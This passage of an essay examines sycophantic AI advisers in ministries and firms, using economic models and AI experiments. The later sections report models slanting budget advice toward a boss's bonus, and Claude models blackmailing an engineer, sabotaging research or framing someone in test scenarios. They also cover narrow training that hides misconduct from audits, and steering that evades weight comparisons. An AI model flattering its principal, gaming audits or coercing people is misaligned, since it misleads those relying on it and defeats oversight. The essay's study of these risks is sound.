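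Letting the model settle the question would be dangerous. A system that accepted correction only from its "real" owner might conclude that the minister had forfeited the office and then refuse a good repair. Courts, parliaments and auditors can also make mistakes about ownership, but people can appeal against their decisions.

In a company, directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, who could object if an executive spent company money on flattery. Customers are not beneficiaries in this sense, so the trust argument gives little support for protecting them, even when the firm is dominant, and a different argument is needed.

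### People who cannot leave

Customers can usually protect themselves by going elsewhere. If a flattering model leads a bakery to make bread that nobody likes, people will stop buying it, and the bakery has a reason to fix the model. But taxpayers can't switch to another finance ministry without moving to another country. They can vote, but only every few years and on many issues at once, and foreign residents often can't vote in national elections.

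In *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights*, Fox-Decent and Criddle (2009) base the state's duties on this kind of dependence. A state assumes powers that the people under it can't resist, and therefore owes citizens and noncitizens alike protection from domination, meaning subjection to someone else's arbitrary power. They add that, to avoid such domination, a fiduciary must be able to give good reasons for thinking her decisions will help the people she acts for. A ministry with a retrained adviser can still explain its decisions, but the minister's wishes have shaped the evidence behind those explanations.

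Private companies can also have power over people, and the law has long classed some of them as businesses affected with a public interest. Suppose one company supplies all the water in a region, and its chief executive retrains the maintenance adviser to stop recommending new pipes. Households will suffer when the old pipes burst, and they can't switch supplier, so they have a claim over that decision. Their claim covers only decisions they can't avoid, so it doesn't extend to the adviser that chooses the company's office furniture.

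A regulator could protect these households without regulating the adviser, by making the company compensate them for every interruption. If the executive's pay followed the company's losses closely enough, the executive would want candid advice even when it was uncomfortable, and the regulator wouldn't need to know how the engineers trained the model. Compensation works badly against a state, because taxpayers would be compensating themselves. The case for protecting candor directly is therefore stronger for governments than for dominant firms.

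### Staff who never object

Human advisers can refuse to help as well as give bad news. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) observes that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders limits what a leader can do. AI staff loyal to one person would remove that limit. In one of the paper's scenarios, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. Some officials resign, but the president goes ahead and the courts allow it. The paper describes this as a risk from AI much more capable than 2025 systems, once institutions such as governments and armies have deployed it.

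Retraining an AI adviser could remove objections very efficiently. A minister who wants a thousand economists to stop objecting has to persuade, frighten or replace them, and some will talk to the press. If a thousand copies of one model do the same work, the ministry can retrain the model once and replace every copy.

But an adviser could candidly tell a president that an order is illegal and then carry it out. MacAskill and Davidson concede that people intent on seizing power will typically ignore a model's objections or instruct it to act differently, and that many users will be able to train its character away. Candor would probably do more good when a leader is drifting into illegality without noticing, or when other officials can read the warning and act on it. To prevent coups, Forethought proposes broader rules, such as that government AI should not serve partisan interests and that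 armies should buy AI from several providers.

Protecting an adviser from its leader could also give too much power to the adviser, or to the people who maintain it. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares AI advisers to the officials of imperial China who sorted and drafted the emperor's documents. The emperor kept the final decision, but these officials often shaped it by controlling what he saw. A minister who can't alter a model and has no other source of forecasts may end up in the emperor's position, even if the model is honest. Niu recommends "auditable friction", which includes keeping records of the evidence the system showed and omitted, and giving people a formal way to challenge the system. A good rule protecting candor would allow such challenges.

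### Two proposed standards

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes text for the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. Under this text, the model should be honest rather than sycophantic, and more willing to disagree when the stakes are high. It should state its view, give a reason and move on. If the user still wants help, the model should give it, because "it's their decision, not yours", unless helping would violate its rules against causing harm. The note is exploratory and took a couple of days, and its author calls the conclusions very tentative.

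In one of the note's examples, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after the safety team reports worrying but inconclusive signs. The suggested reply warns that anyone in that position would be tempted to overrate their company's safety culture. It asks what would ever make the company pause, and recommends involving the board and outside auditors. In another example, an executive dismisses the safety researchers' fears as science fiction and wants to justify giving them little computing power. The model objects once more, then suggests an honest way to explain the decision.

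A budget adviser that followed this guidance would report the shortfall, perhaps suggest asking the tax office to check it, and then help with whatever budget the minister chose. This largely answers the worry that an unelected system might override elected people. But the note also advises against challenging how users frame a question if that would frustrate them. It suggests asking whether they would thank the model, now or in hindsight, and a minister tired of bad news might never do so.

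The guidance is also addressed to developers, so it does not bind an owner who holds the weights and wants to train the behavior away. MacAskill and Davidson think people might criticise leading AI companies that let customers remove a model's ethical constraints, or might come to regard the practice as normal.

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Institutions could certify systems before release and judge disputed statements afterwards, holding the developer or the principal responsible. The paper also considers systems whose own principal could not make them lie. It argues for public standards partly because truthful AI benefits people other than the buyer, so the market will supply too little of it. The leader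 in the illustration is an extreme case of such a buyer, getting only 1% of the benefit.

This standard always allows silence, so it requires less than candor. A model would breach it by stating that receipts are on target when the tax office's figures clearly show otherwise. But if the minister asked for three reasons to be confident in the plan, the model could give three true ones without mentioning the shortfall. Forethought's guidance covers this omission better, because it encourages the model to raise anything a person with integrity would feel obliged to mention.

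### Candor or orthodoxy?

A duty of candor could turn into a duty to repeat the official truth. The enforcer may be wrong, and even one who is usually right would change what developers train for. *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a standard meant to require truth in practice requires credibility to whoever does the certifying. The most efficient way to meet such a standard is to optimise for credibility, which may not lead to the truth. The ministry's engineers would then be training the adviser to win the certifier's approval instead of the minister's, and it could become sycophantic toward the certifier.

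Niu retells an ancient story about Zhao Gao, a chancellor of the Qin dynasty, who brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao was testing who would contradict him, and he later had those officials prosecuted. A government that controlled the certifier could likewise test which AI advisers would contradict it.

*Truthful AI* discusses these dangers, including the risks that special interests capture the institutions, that standards entrench current opinion, and that the arrangement becomes a "Ministry of Truth", and it suggests safeguards. One suggestion in an Alignment Forum discussion of the paper was to let people opt in to a standard and choose among competing evaluators. Another view was that competing evaluators would just mean several censorship regimes, which might be better than one but worse than none.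 Choice may well protect ordinary users, but it would not restrain the minister, who could opt out or pick the most accommodating evaluator.

The narrower rule, which forbids only training on the minister's approval, avoids much of this problem. If the ministry's model forecasts growth of 1.2% and the central bank's forecasts 2%, both can be candid, as long as each reports what its evidence supports. A rule that made them agree would enforce orthodoxy. Moral and political advice is a harder case. Forethought wants models to base their disagreement on "uncontroversial principles like the common good and proper process", but people who argue about budgets often disagree about what the common good is.

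### A second opinion, disclosure or a ban

The least intrusive protection is to let the minister retrain the ministry's model while an independent body runs an unaltered one and publishes its forecasts. The harm argument is enough to justify this, because the minister would lose only a monopoly on official forecasts. The forecasts would have to reach parliament, or someone else who could act on them, because the leader in the illustration benefits from not hearing them and would probably not read them.

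Disclosure would require the ministry to reveal that it had trained its adviser on the minister's ratings. The trust argument supports this, since people can't judge how an official has used something held on their behalf without knowing what the official did. Parliament and lenders could then discount the forecasts. Disclosure would help the water company's customers less, because they would learn that the maintenance advice was unreliable but still have no other supplier.

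A ban is easiest to justify for a government's official advisers, where the trust and dependence arguments both apply. It should prohibit training the model on an officeholder's approval but still allow the ministry to repair it. Ministers would remain free to use a flattering model privately. For a dominant firm, liability and an independent check on decisions that customers can't avoid seem a better first step, and a ban would be reasonable only if those failed.

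Even for governments, a ban might add only a little to the milder protections. Suppose an independent forecast sent to parliament would avert half the loss in the illustration. A ban could then save at most another 100 million, and only if the leader obeyed it. A ban would matter more in a government where AI had replaced most of the staff, because fewer officials would be left to read the independent forecast and object.

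## Economic and political models of advice and broken promises

An adviser can stop being candid even when the person it serves wants the truth. Economists first worked this out for human employees. Their explanation starts with a manager who must judge an estimate without being able to check it, and who may have only their own opinion to compare it with.

### Judging advice by what the boss already thinks

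The classic model is Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). Suppose a minister hires a human economist to estimate how far tax receipts will fall below plan. Good estimates take effort, so the minister wants to pay more for them, but nobody will know the true figure until long after the economist is paid. The minister has a rough private estimate, and pays the economist more the closer her estimate is to it.

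This works well until the economist picks up a hint of what the minister thinks. Without one, her best guess at the minister's figure is her own honest figure, because both are trying to estimate the same thing. Working harder brings her closer to the truth and therefore, on average, closer to the minister.

Call her own estimate S, the minister's private estimate B and the hint H. S and B each equal the true figure plus an independent error, and H equals B plus a further error. Let v_S, v_B and v_H be the variances of the three errors, meaning their average squared size. If her pay falls with the square of the gap between her report and B, she earns most by reporting her best estimate of B. Judging from S alone, she would expect B to lie around S with variance v_S + v_B, because the two errors add up. Judging from H alone, she would expect it to lie around H with variance v_H. The usual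 way to combine two noisy estimates is to give more weight to the less noisy one, which here means:

best-paid report = w·H + (1 − w)·S, where w = (v_S + v_B) / (v_S + v_B + v_H)

An honest economist would also give H some weight, since the minister may know something she doesn't. But if she were estimating the truth instead of B, that weight would be only v_S / (v_S + v_B + v_H). Estimating B adds v_B / (v_S + v_B + v_H) to the weight on H. This excess is zero only if the minister's own estimate is perfect, which would make the economist's advice unnecessary.

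Suppose her evidence points to a shortfall of 6%, and a passing remark suggests that the minister expects 1%. With v_S at 1, v_B at 4 and v_H at 1, her honest estimate is 5.2%, but the report that pays her best is 1.8%. The hint also removes most of her incentive to do research. Perfect research would cut the expected squared gap between her report and B from 5 to 4 without the hint, but only from 0.83 to 0.80 with it.

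The minister in this story isn't vain and would much prefer the honest figure. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up performance pay in order to keep its employees honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), however, show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both effort and truthful reports. The problem would then be crude pay schemes, and a minister's thumbs-up is an extremely crude one.

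Competition for promotion can have the same effect as pay. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins find that employees agree too much when their supervisor already holds a strong opinion and little further information arrives. A long-range budget forecast for a confident minister meets both conditions.

The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* raises a good objection to the model. A sensible boss in the model would hide B until the last possible moment, but real bosses of yes-men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests that they may be displaying dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Either way, v_H is small in practice, and it is probably smaller still for an AI adviser, because users often put their opinion in the question. An owner who retrains a model on the minister's ratings gives it hundreds more hints about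 B. As v_H approaches zero, w approaches one and the adviser's own evidence disappears from the report.

### Correcting for flattery

A minister who suspects flattery could try to correct for it. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Ingratiation and favoritism in organizations*, find that a manager who tries to infer the worker's real opinion can limit the damage. In the example, a minister who knew the weights and the hint could infer the economist's 6% from the reported 1.8%. But if the minister misjudged the hint by half a point, the inferred figure would be off by two and a half points.

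An appendix to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. Two users lean in opposite directions, and the AI shifts its message to each user toward that user's leaning. Users who expect the right amount of sycophancy subtract it, and on average it doesn't distort their choices. Users who expect too little treat the part they don't subtract as evidence for their own side.

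The same thing can happen when an AI supplies examples, according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). If the minister asks for past years that resemble this one, the model might pick only years in which receipts recovered. If the minister takes them for a fair sample, each example will make the minister more confident without adding any information. Even a perfectly rational reader would make this mistake if they didn't know how the model chose the years.

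The minister who ordered the retraining at least knows to discount the forecasts, but a successor or lender who never heard about the order doesn't.

### When agreement earns no reward

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that flattery can be a company's best strategy even if nobody rewards agreement. They consider a company that advertises how accurate its AI is at, say, mathematics. A user wants help with something else, such as her taxes, and doesn't know whether the AI is equally good at that. The AI is less accurate on taxes, but the company wants her to believe it is just as good.

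Before releasing the model, the company chooses a rule for turning the model's estimate into the answer the user sees. The rule represents training, since a company can't consider each reply individually. Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's prior opinion than the model's estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away.

If users check nothing, the company does better to exaggerate than to flatter them. Answers far from the user's prior opinion suggest a good model, because a source with strong evidence often moves far from that opinion, while one with weak evidence should stay near it. In the paper's main example, the advertised model puts a weight of 0.97 on its evidence and the actual one a weight of 0.30, with the rest going to the prior opinion. The company's best rule then multiplies each estimate's distance from the user's opinion by √(0.97/0.30),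 or about 1.8. The factor falls to about 1.19 if the user checks a quarter of all answers regardless of content, and is still 1.06 if the user checks every answer.

The result changes if the user mostly checks surprising answers. Suppose she never checks an answer that matches her opinion exactly, and checks more often as answers move away from it, up to a quarter of the time. A check tends to hurt the company even when the model has answered truthfully, because a less accurate model makes larger errors. Answers near the user's opinion are checked less often. With the same two weights, the company's best rule is sycophantic for about 85% of the model's estimates and exaggerates only the most surprising ones.

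Checking only surprising answers can be sensible for the person doing it. Cheng and Reshidi give the example of a user who takes the blame for an error only if the answer led her to depart from the status quo, and many officials are in that position. Niu adds that approving a polished draft takes less work than reconstructing the record behind it. A ministry checks this way when it accepts a forecast of "on plan" without review but sends every other forecast for review.

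This weakens the case for the narrow rule that would forbid only training on a minister's approval, because a developer could obey that rule and still gain from answers that attract no scrutiny. More checking wouldn't fully solve the problem, since Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes complete truthfulness the best policy. But they describe what would be profitable for a company, and offer no evidence that any company trains its models this way. Their argument also concerns a seller with a reputation to protect, so it fits a developer better than a ministry that already owns its model. And the sycophancy disappears as the model's accuracy on the topic approaches the advertised level, so a developer that published its model's record on tax forecasts, and not only on mathematics, would have much less to hide.

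### Preferring loyalty to ability

Some leaders have a reason to avoid capable advisers. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a dictator who fears that the vizier, or chief minister, will join a plot. A capable vizier can tell strong plotters from weak ones, and so knows when treason is likely to succeed.

A made-up example shows why this makes ability dangerous. Half of all plotters are strong enough to win. Staying loyal is worth 2 to the vizier, joining a winning plot is worth 10, and joining a losing one is worth -10. A vizier who can't tell strong plotters from weak ones has an expected payoff of 0 from treason, and so stays loyal. One who can tell them apart will betray the dictator whenever a strong plotter turns up. A dictator who feels vulnerable may therefore prefer a less able vizier.

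In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin calls this a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is of little use for precise forecasts. A newer model, which Gehlbach previews in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, has a softer conclusion. The vizier may seize power himself, and rulers generally recruit people who are neither too competent nor too incompetent. A bumbling ruler may do without a deputy, while a very able ruler can risk having an able one.

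An AI budget adviser isn't trying to replace the leader, so the fear of treason carries over only in an altered form. The leader may suspect that the developer has built in loyalties of its own, or worry that a candid forecast will reach rivals. But the leader no longer has to look for a mediocre adviser, because retraining can make a capable one agreeable, which no dictator could do to a vizier. The errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found in models trained for warmth suggest that some trade-off between loyalty and competence remains, though perhaps a much milder one.

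### Promises that a ruler can take back

Suppose the minister understands all this and publicly promises never to train the adviser on ministerial ratings. Parliament has little reason to believe the promise, since the minister can withdraw it at will. Economists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a promise is hard to make believable if the promiser can later break it without punishment.

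The best-known historical account is *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast. They argued that English kings had trouble borrowing because a king who could change the rules could also decide not to repay. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and judges had more protection from dismissal, so lenders could trust the government to repay. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. A war with France explains part of the borrowing, but the government also needed willing lenders.

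On this view, a limit on the ruler's power can benefit the ruler. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) makes the same point without assuming a parliament or courts of law. In the model, a ruler needs captains to fight off challengers, and the captains fight only if they expect the ruler to pay them afterwards. Once a battle is over, the ruler is tempted not to pay them.

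His formulas show when the captains can trust the ruler. Take a ruler who collects 100 a year, discounts the future at 5% a year, and faces a challenger with fifteen captains every five years on average. Each captain bears a cost of 5 in battle. If the ruler also has fifteen captains, they need 2.5 a year each to make fighting worthwhile. (The odds of victory depend on the size of the two forces, with Myerson's exponent set at 1.5.)

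| What the ruler does | Value of the reign to the ruler |
|---|---|
| Pays all fifteen captains | 417 |
| Stops paying one, and only that captain leaves | 419 |
| Stops paying one, and all fifteen leave | 400 |

If the captains never talk to each other, the ruler gains by quietly cheating one of them. They can foresee this, so the promise to all fifteen isn't credible. If they meet regularly at court and would all desert over one captain's complaint, a ruler who cheats one keeps the full 100 a year only until the next challenger arrives, so the ruler does better to keep the promise. Myerson proves that a ruler without such a court would always gain from being able to commit to a larger force.

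Retraining an AI adviser closely resembles the second row. Myerson remarks that even one courtier's unexpected absence can warn the others that something is wrong. Retraining causes no such absence, and once the ministry has replaced every copy of the model, no copy is left to contradict the others. Any "court" that protects an AI adviser must therefore consist of people or institutions outside the model, such as parliament, the tax office or the state's lenders, and they need some way to learn of the retraining.

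They also need to be free to talk about it. In a later paper on investment, Myerson notes that a ruler in a tightly controlled state can seize investors' assets at little political risk, while in a state with free speech the same seizure could cause a scandal that brings down the leadership. But information alone may not be enough. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain dictators only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers. By that standard, an AI ethics board that could only write to the minister would not be a constraint.

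Another weakness of a veto is that it doesn't make anyone supply the model with new data or pay for its upkeep. If a minister needs an outside body's consent to retrain a candid adviser, that body can keep the old weights in place, but the minister may still be able to let the adviser go out of date.

### How much punishment a promise needs

A simple repeated game puts numbers on the problem. The minister can silence the adviser and gain g once, for instance by avoiding embarrassing forecasts before an election. With probability q, somebody finds out. The minister then forfeits b in every later year, perhaps because parliament stops trusting the ministry's figures. The discount factor δ is the value today of avoiding a loss of 1 next year, and it lies between 0 and 1. The whole series of later losses is worth

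bδ + bδ² + bδ³ + … = b·δ/(1 − δ)

and discovery happens only with probability q, so the minister keeps the promise if

q·b·δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

Let b be 1 and g be 5, so that silencing the adviser is worth as much as avoiding five years of punishment, before discounting. If the minister cares equally about every year in office and not at all about what comes later, δ is the chance of still being in office a year from now, and δ/(1 − δ) is the number of further years the minister expects to serve.

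| Chance of detection (q) | Lowest δ at which the promise holds | Further years in office the minister must expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 50 |

A minister who expects two more years in office would break the promise even if detection were certain. To prevent that, the yearly punishment would have to rise from 1 to 2.5, or to 25 if the chance of detection were one in ten.

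Retraining makes both sides of the inequality worse. It costs far less than silencing a department of human economists, so the minister keeps nearly all of g, and it is hard to see from outside, which lowers q. Efficient administration may lower q further. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after controlling for AI growth in each country. Niu's explanation is that such governments handle more failures internally before the public notices, though they may have had fewer failures to begin with.

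Keeping old weights could help a good deal. The table assumes that the minister risks discovery only once, but if an archive holds the earlier model, an auditor can compare the two versions in any later year. If the chance of discovery is one in ten every year instead of one in ten once, the lowest δ falls from 0.98 to 0.90, and the minister has to expect about nine more years in office instead of fifty. Nine years is still longer than most ministers can expect to serve.

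The game may understate the minister's temptation to retrain the adviser, because it assumes that the minister gains only once, when the relief of hearing no bad news could last for years. It also assumes that the minister weighs gains against losses, but a minister who sincerely believes that the adviser is broken may not think of retraining it as breaking a promise.

### Somebody has to impose the penalty

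The formula assumes that someone will make the minister pay b. In his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Leonid Hurwicz questioned such assumptions. He pointed out that economists design rules as if people could choose only among legal moves, when they can also break the rules or bribe the referee. Appointing a second guardian to watch the first raises the same question about the second. The chain of guardians can end if one of them prefers to be honest, or if they can check one another.

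Prendergast's logic suggests how a guardian might fail without taking a bribe. If the minister decides whether to renew an auditor's contract and can't easily tell a good audit from a bad one, the auditor gains by guessing what the minister hopes to read. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) describes a similar problem inside firms. Supervisors may favor the employees they like, but a firm that monitors its supervisors directly risks turning them into yes-men. Prendergast and Topel argue that firms often do better with indirect methods, such as bureaucratic procedures, wages attached to jobs, and pay that depends less on performance. For an auditor of AI advisers, the equivalent would be a fixed term and a salary, neither of which the minister can change.

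### An adviser with no career

In Prendergast's model, the manager pays for agreement only because effort needs a reward. A ministry doesn't have to pay or otherwise motivate a language model to read the tax figures carefully, so the minister doesn't have this reason to reward agreement. The minister could avoid this source of conformity by not training the language model on ministerial ratings.

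If the minister does train on them, the ratings work like pay. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models a system trained on human feedback as an agent whose utility equals its reward. The agent can't represent everything that people value, so it uses a simpler picture in which either agreement or honesty earns the reward. Feedback that favors agreement can then make sycophancy the rational choice. The comparison with pay fails once training ends. A human economist can return to honest forecasts when a new minister arrives, but a model whose weights have changed will keep agreeing with the old minister's opinions until someone retrains it.

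A model also can't refuse to serve a ruler who breaks promises. Myerson's captains stay home if they expect the ruler to cheat them, so even a selfish ruler wants to be trustworthy. The minister doesn't need the adviser's trust, so the only pressure to keep the promise comes from other people who rely on the forecasts. Lenders may charge a government less interest if they believe its figures. A government that borrows little, or already has a reputation for rosy forecasts, has less to lose by breaking the promise.

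The engineers who carry out the order do have careers and pay, and they may be the only people who know it was given. In Myerson's terms, they are the captains who could complain to the rest of the court. But the minister pays them, and can probably judge their work only by whether the new forecasts look right.

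## Experiments on AI models

A ministry that never trains its adviser on the minister's ratings may still get slanted advice, because a model might favor whoever it reports to without being rewarded for it. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested this on eight models from eight companies.

### A reporting line and a bonus

Researchers invented a company that makes cleaning chemicals and asked each model how much it should spend on a project. In one version, the project is a $75,000 research program whose lead chemist has just left. Cutting it would raise this year's operating income, but the company would lose a product that might eventually bring in more than $1 million a year. A separate document shows that the chief executive will get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reaches $9.8 million.

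In half of the trials, projected income was $30,000 short of that target, so a cut could win the chief executive the bonus. In the other half, income was already above the target. So and Imas also varied two sentences in the model's standing instructions to have it report to the chief executive, the board or an outside audit firm, and the request for advice named the same recipient. Every version told the model to be objective and to consider long-term value. The experiment comprised 5,757 trials, each in a new conversation.

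When the bonus was at stake, models reporting to the chief executive raised their recommended cut by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, or about $6,000 of the $75,000. Models reporting to the auditor raised it by 4.3 points, and those reporting to the board by 3.5. Some increase may be reasonable, since any adviser might recommend a larger cut when a company is about to miss its target. The effect of reporting to the chief executive is therefore better measured by the 3.8-point gap between those models and the ones reporting to the auditor.

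The statistical evidence for that gap is weak. Even a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, gives a p-value of 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-sided test gives 0.129, and the 95% interval runs from -1.1 to 8.6 points. The gap between the chief executive and the board and auditor combined is 4.2 points, with p-values of 0.027 (one-sided) and 0.055 (two-sided).

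Other results make the effect more believable. As a placebo, So and Imas used an equipment purchase that would not affect operating income, and in that case the bonus made no detectable difference under any reporting line. The sums recommended are also suggestive, because funding the research program at $45,000 saves exactly the $30,000 needed for the bonus. When the bonus was at stake, models reporting to the chief executive recommended exactly $45,000 in 30 of 320 trials, compared with 13 of 320 for models reporting to the auditor. When the bonus was already safe, neither group ever recommended that amount.

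The best evidence comes from a follow-up with four models, all of which reported to the chief executive. The recommended cut rose by 12.2 points when the chief executive would receive the bonus, but by only 4.2 when another executive would. In a third version, there was no bonus, only a profit target that the company had announced to shareholders, and the cut rose by 13.6 points. So the effect doesn't require personal gain for the boss. The models may adopt whatever target the documents attach to their boss or their company. A minister has no bonus, but "receipts on plan" is a target of this kind, so an untrained budget adviser might lean toward it. However, the experiment covered only investment decisions, not forecasts.

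In another follow-up, the documents included the amount of future value the cut would destroy. The gap between models reporting to the chief executive and those reporting to the auditor was then 7.8 points across six models. This excludes DeepSeek R1, which moved sharply the other way and reduces the gap to 4.2 points if included. Nearly all of the 7.8-point gap came from models reporting to the auditor, which cut 6.9 points less when the bonus was at stake. Those reporting to the chief executive barely changed. Reporting to an auditor may do more to make an adviser skeptical than reporting to a chief executive does to make it loyal.

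The models also differed widely. In the main study, five of them (from xAI, Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba) raised their cuts by 9.5 to 18.8 points when they reported to the chief executive and the bonus was at stake. OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no such effect. But o4-mini responded by 7.9 points in the bonus follow-up, when the document said explicitly that the bonus would go to "the CEO to whom you report". After pilot tests, So and Imas chose the eight models partly to include some likely to respond and some not, so "five of eight" doesn't estimate how common the problem is. The models are also old. Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini came out long before Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and newer models could be better or worse.

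### Which instructions helped

So and Imas also added a sentence or two to the instructions of models that reported to the chief executive. The table covers the four models for which they could make a full comparison.

| Added instruction | Extra cut when the bonus is at stake |
|---|---|
| None | 9.7 points |
| An independent auditor will review your recommendation | 11.1 points |
| Consider all stakeholders, not only your supervisor | 10.3 points |
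| State any conflicts of interest before you recommend | 7.3 points |
| The bonus is a conflict of interest and must not influence you | 1.9 points |

Only the last instruction made a clear difference. The others could easily have had no effect, given the uncertainty in the estimates. Some comparisons also mix data from April and July, and the models could have changed in between.

Announcing an audit had no measurable effect here, although it would give a human adviser a reason to be careful. The instruction that worked named the interest at stake, so whoever writes it has to know what the boss wants. The boss often controls the instructions too. A chief executive is unlikely to tell the adviser to disregard the executive's bonus, but a board could add that instruction and forbid its removal. Similarly, a parliament could require a ministry's adviser to disregard the minister's public promises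 when it forecasts receipts.

The owner can also use instructions to make a model more agreeable. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested how the agreeableness of an assigned persona affected sycophancy in 13 small open-weight models. The effect was strong in some, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and much weaker in others, such as GPT-OSS 20B. Baseline rates of sycophancy also varied, from 12% to 100%. A ministry that picks a model without measuring its baseline rate may therefore get a very agreeable adviser without instructing or retraining it.

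### How little training it takes

The warmth training by Ibrahim and colleagues needed little data or hardware. It made two passes through 3,667 model replies from 1,617 conversations, and a server with two or three high-end chips was enough for the four open-weight models. Most ministries could afford such a server, and a busy ministry could collect as many replies from its own files.

The gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened from 7.4 percentage points to 11.9 when the user sounded sad, and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. A minister who complains about another week of bad news might therefore get a worse forecast from a warm model than an official who asks the same question neutrally. But Ibrahim and colleagues trained for tone and never used a principal's ratings as the reward, so although their results show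 how easily accuracy can suffer, they don't measure what the minister's order would do.

An owner can also change how agreeable a model is while it runs. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by researchers working with Anthropic, identified a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy by comparing the model's average activity when it gave sycophantic replies with its average activity when it didn't. Adding this direction to the model's activity made it more sycophantic, and subtracting it made it less so. Training that increased sycophancy also shifted the activity along this direction, so engineers can measure that shift to watch for sycophancy during training.

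Steering a model toward an ordinary role can also reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered one Gemma and one Qwen model toward critical roles such as skeptic and judge. The selected roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built direction in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. The skeptic and judge directions caused no errors on a check of 16 facts, but the study did not test for harm to the models' general abilities.

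This kind of steering leaves the weights unchanged. A rule that covered only retraining would not apply to it, and an auditor who compared the ministry's weights with the originals would find no difference. To detect the steering, the auditor would also have to inspect the software that runs the model.

### How far trained character reaches

A developer that wants its model to stay candid can't train it on every question a minister might ask, so the training has to carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines when this happens, though it tests for serious misconduct rather than sycophancy. The researchers put models in fictional situations where a model could reach a goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time.

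Training the model on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in stories similar to the test reduced its rate of misconduct only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%. A very different set, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives careful advice, did as well as the larger set with one twenty-eighth of the text. It also led to better results on a broader audit, so the model had apparently learned more than how to pass the original test.

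Anthropic used the narrower method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, training it on stories that resembled the test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A ministry's engineers who knew an auditor's questions about candor could deliberately train an adviser in the same way, so that it answered those questions well but its other forecasts stayed as rosy as before.

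Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often in stories that gave the AI a name other than Claude. If candor also depends on the name, a ministry could unintentionally weaken it by renaming the adviser.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues report methods that worked on particular tests and warn that these may not work as well on more capable models. This limitation could hurt or help a ministry. The developer's honesty training might not affect the adviser's budget forecasts, but retraining the adviser on the minister's ratings of those forecasts might also leave its advice on flood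 defences unchanged.

### What survives later training

Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether good character lasts. They trained several versions of a small Claude model, some of them on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and then gave all the versions further reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the constitution stayed ahead throughout. But the later training rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. A minister who rewards agreement would be training the model against candor, which is a much harder test.

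Earlier training can also affect what a model learns from later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models can adopt different values after identical fine-tuning if their developers first trained them on documents describing different guidelines. The same minister's ratings might therefore damage one adviser more than another, and a developer might be able to train a model beforehand to resist them somewhat.

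But such resistance probably wouldn't stop a determined owner. OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad material, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. A small amount of further fine-tuning could reverse the misbehavior, even on unrelated data. Brief training may be able to remove a good character too. Ibrahim and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They retrained models that developers had already trained to be useful assistants, and a few thousand friendly replies still made the models less accurate and more sycophantic.

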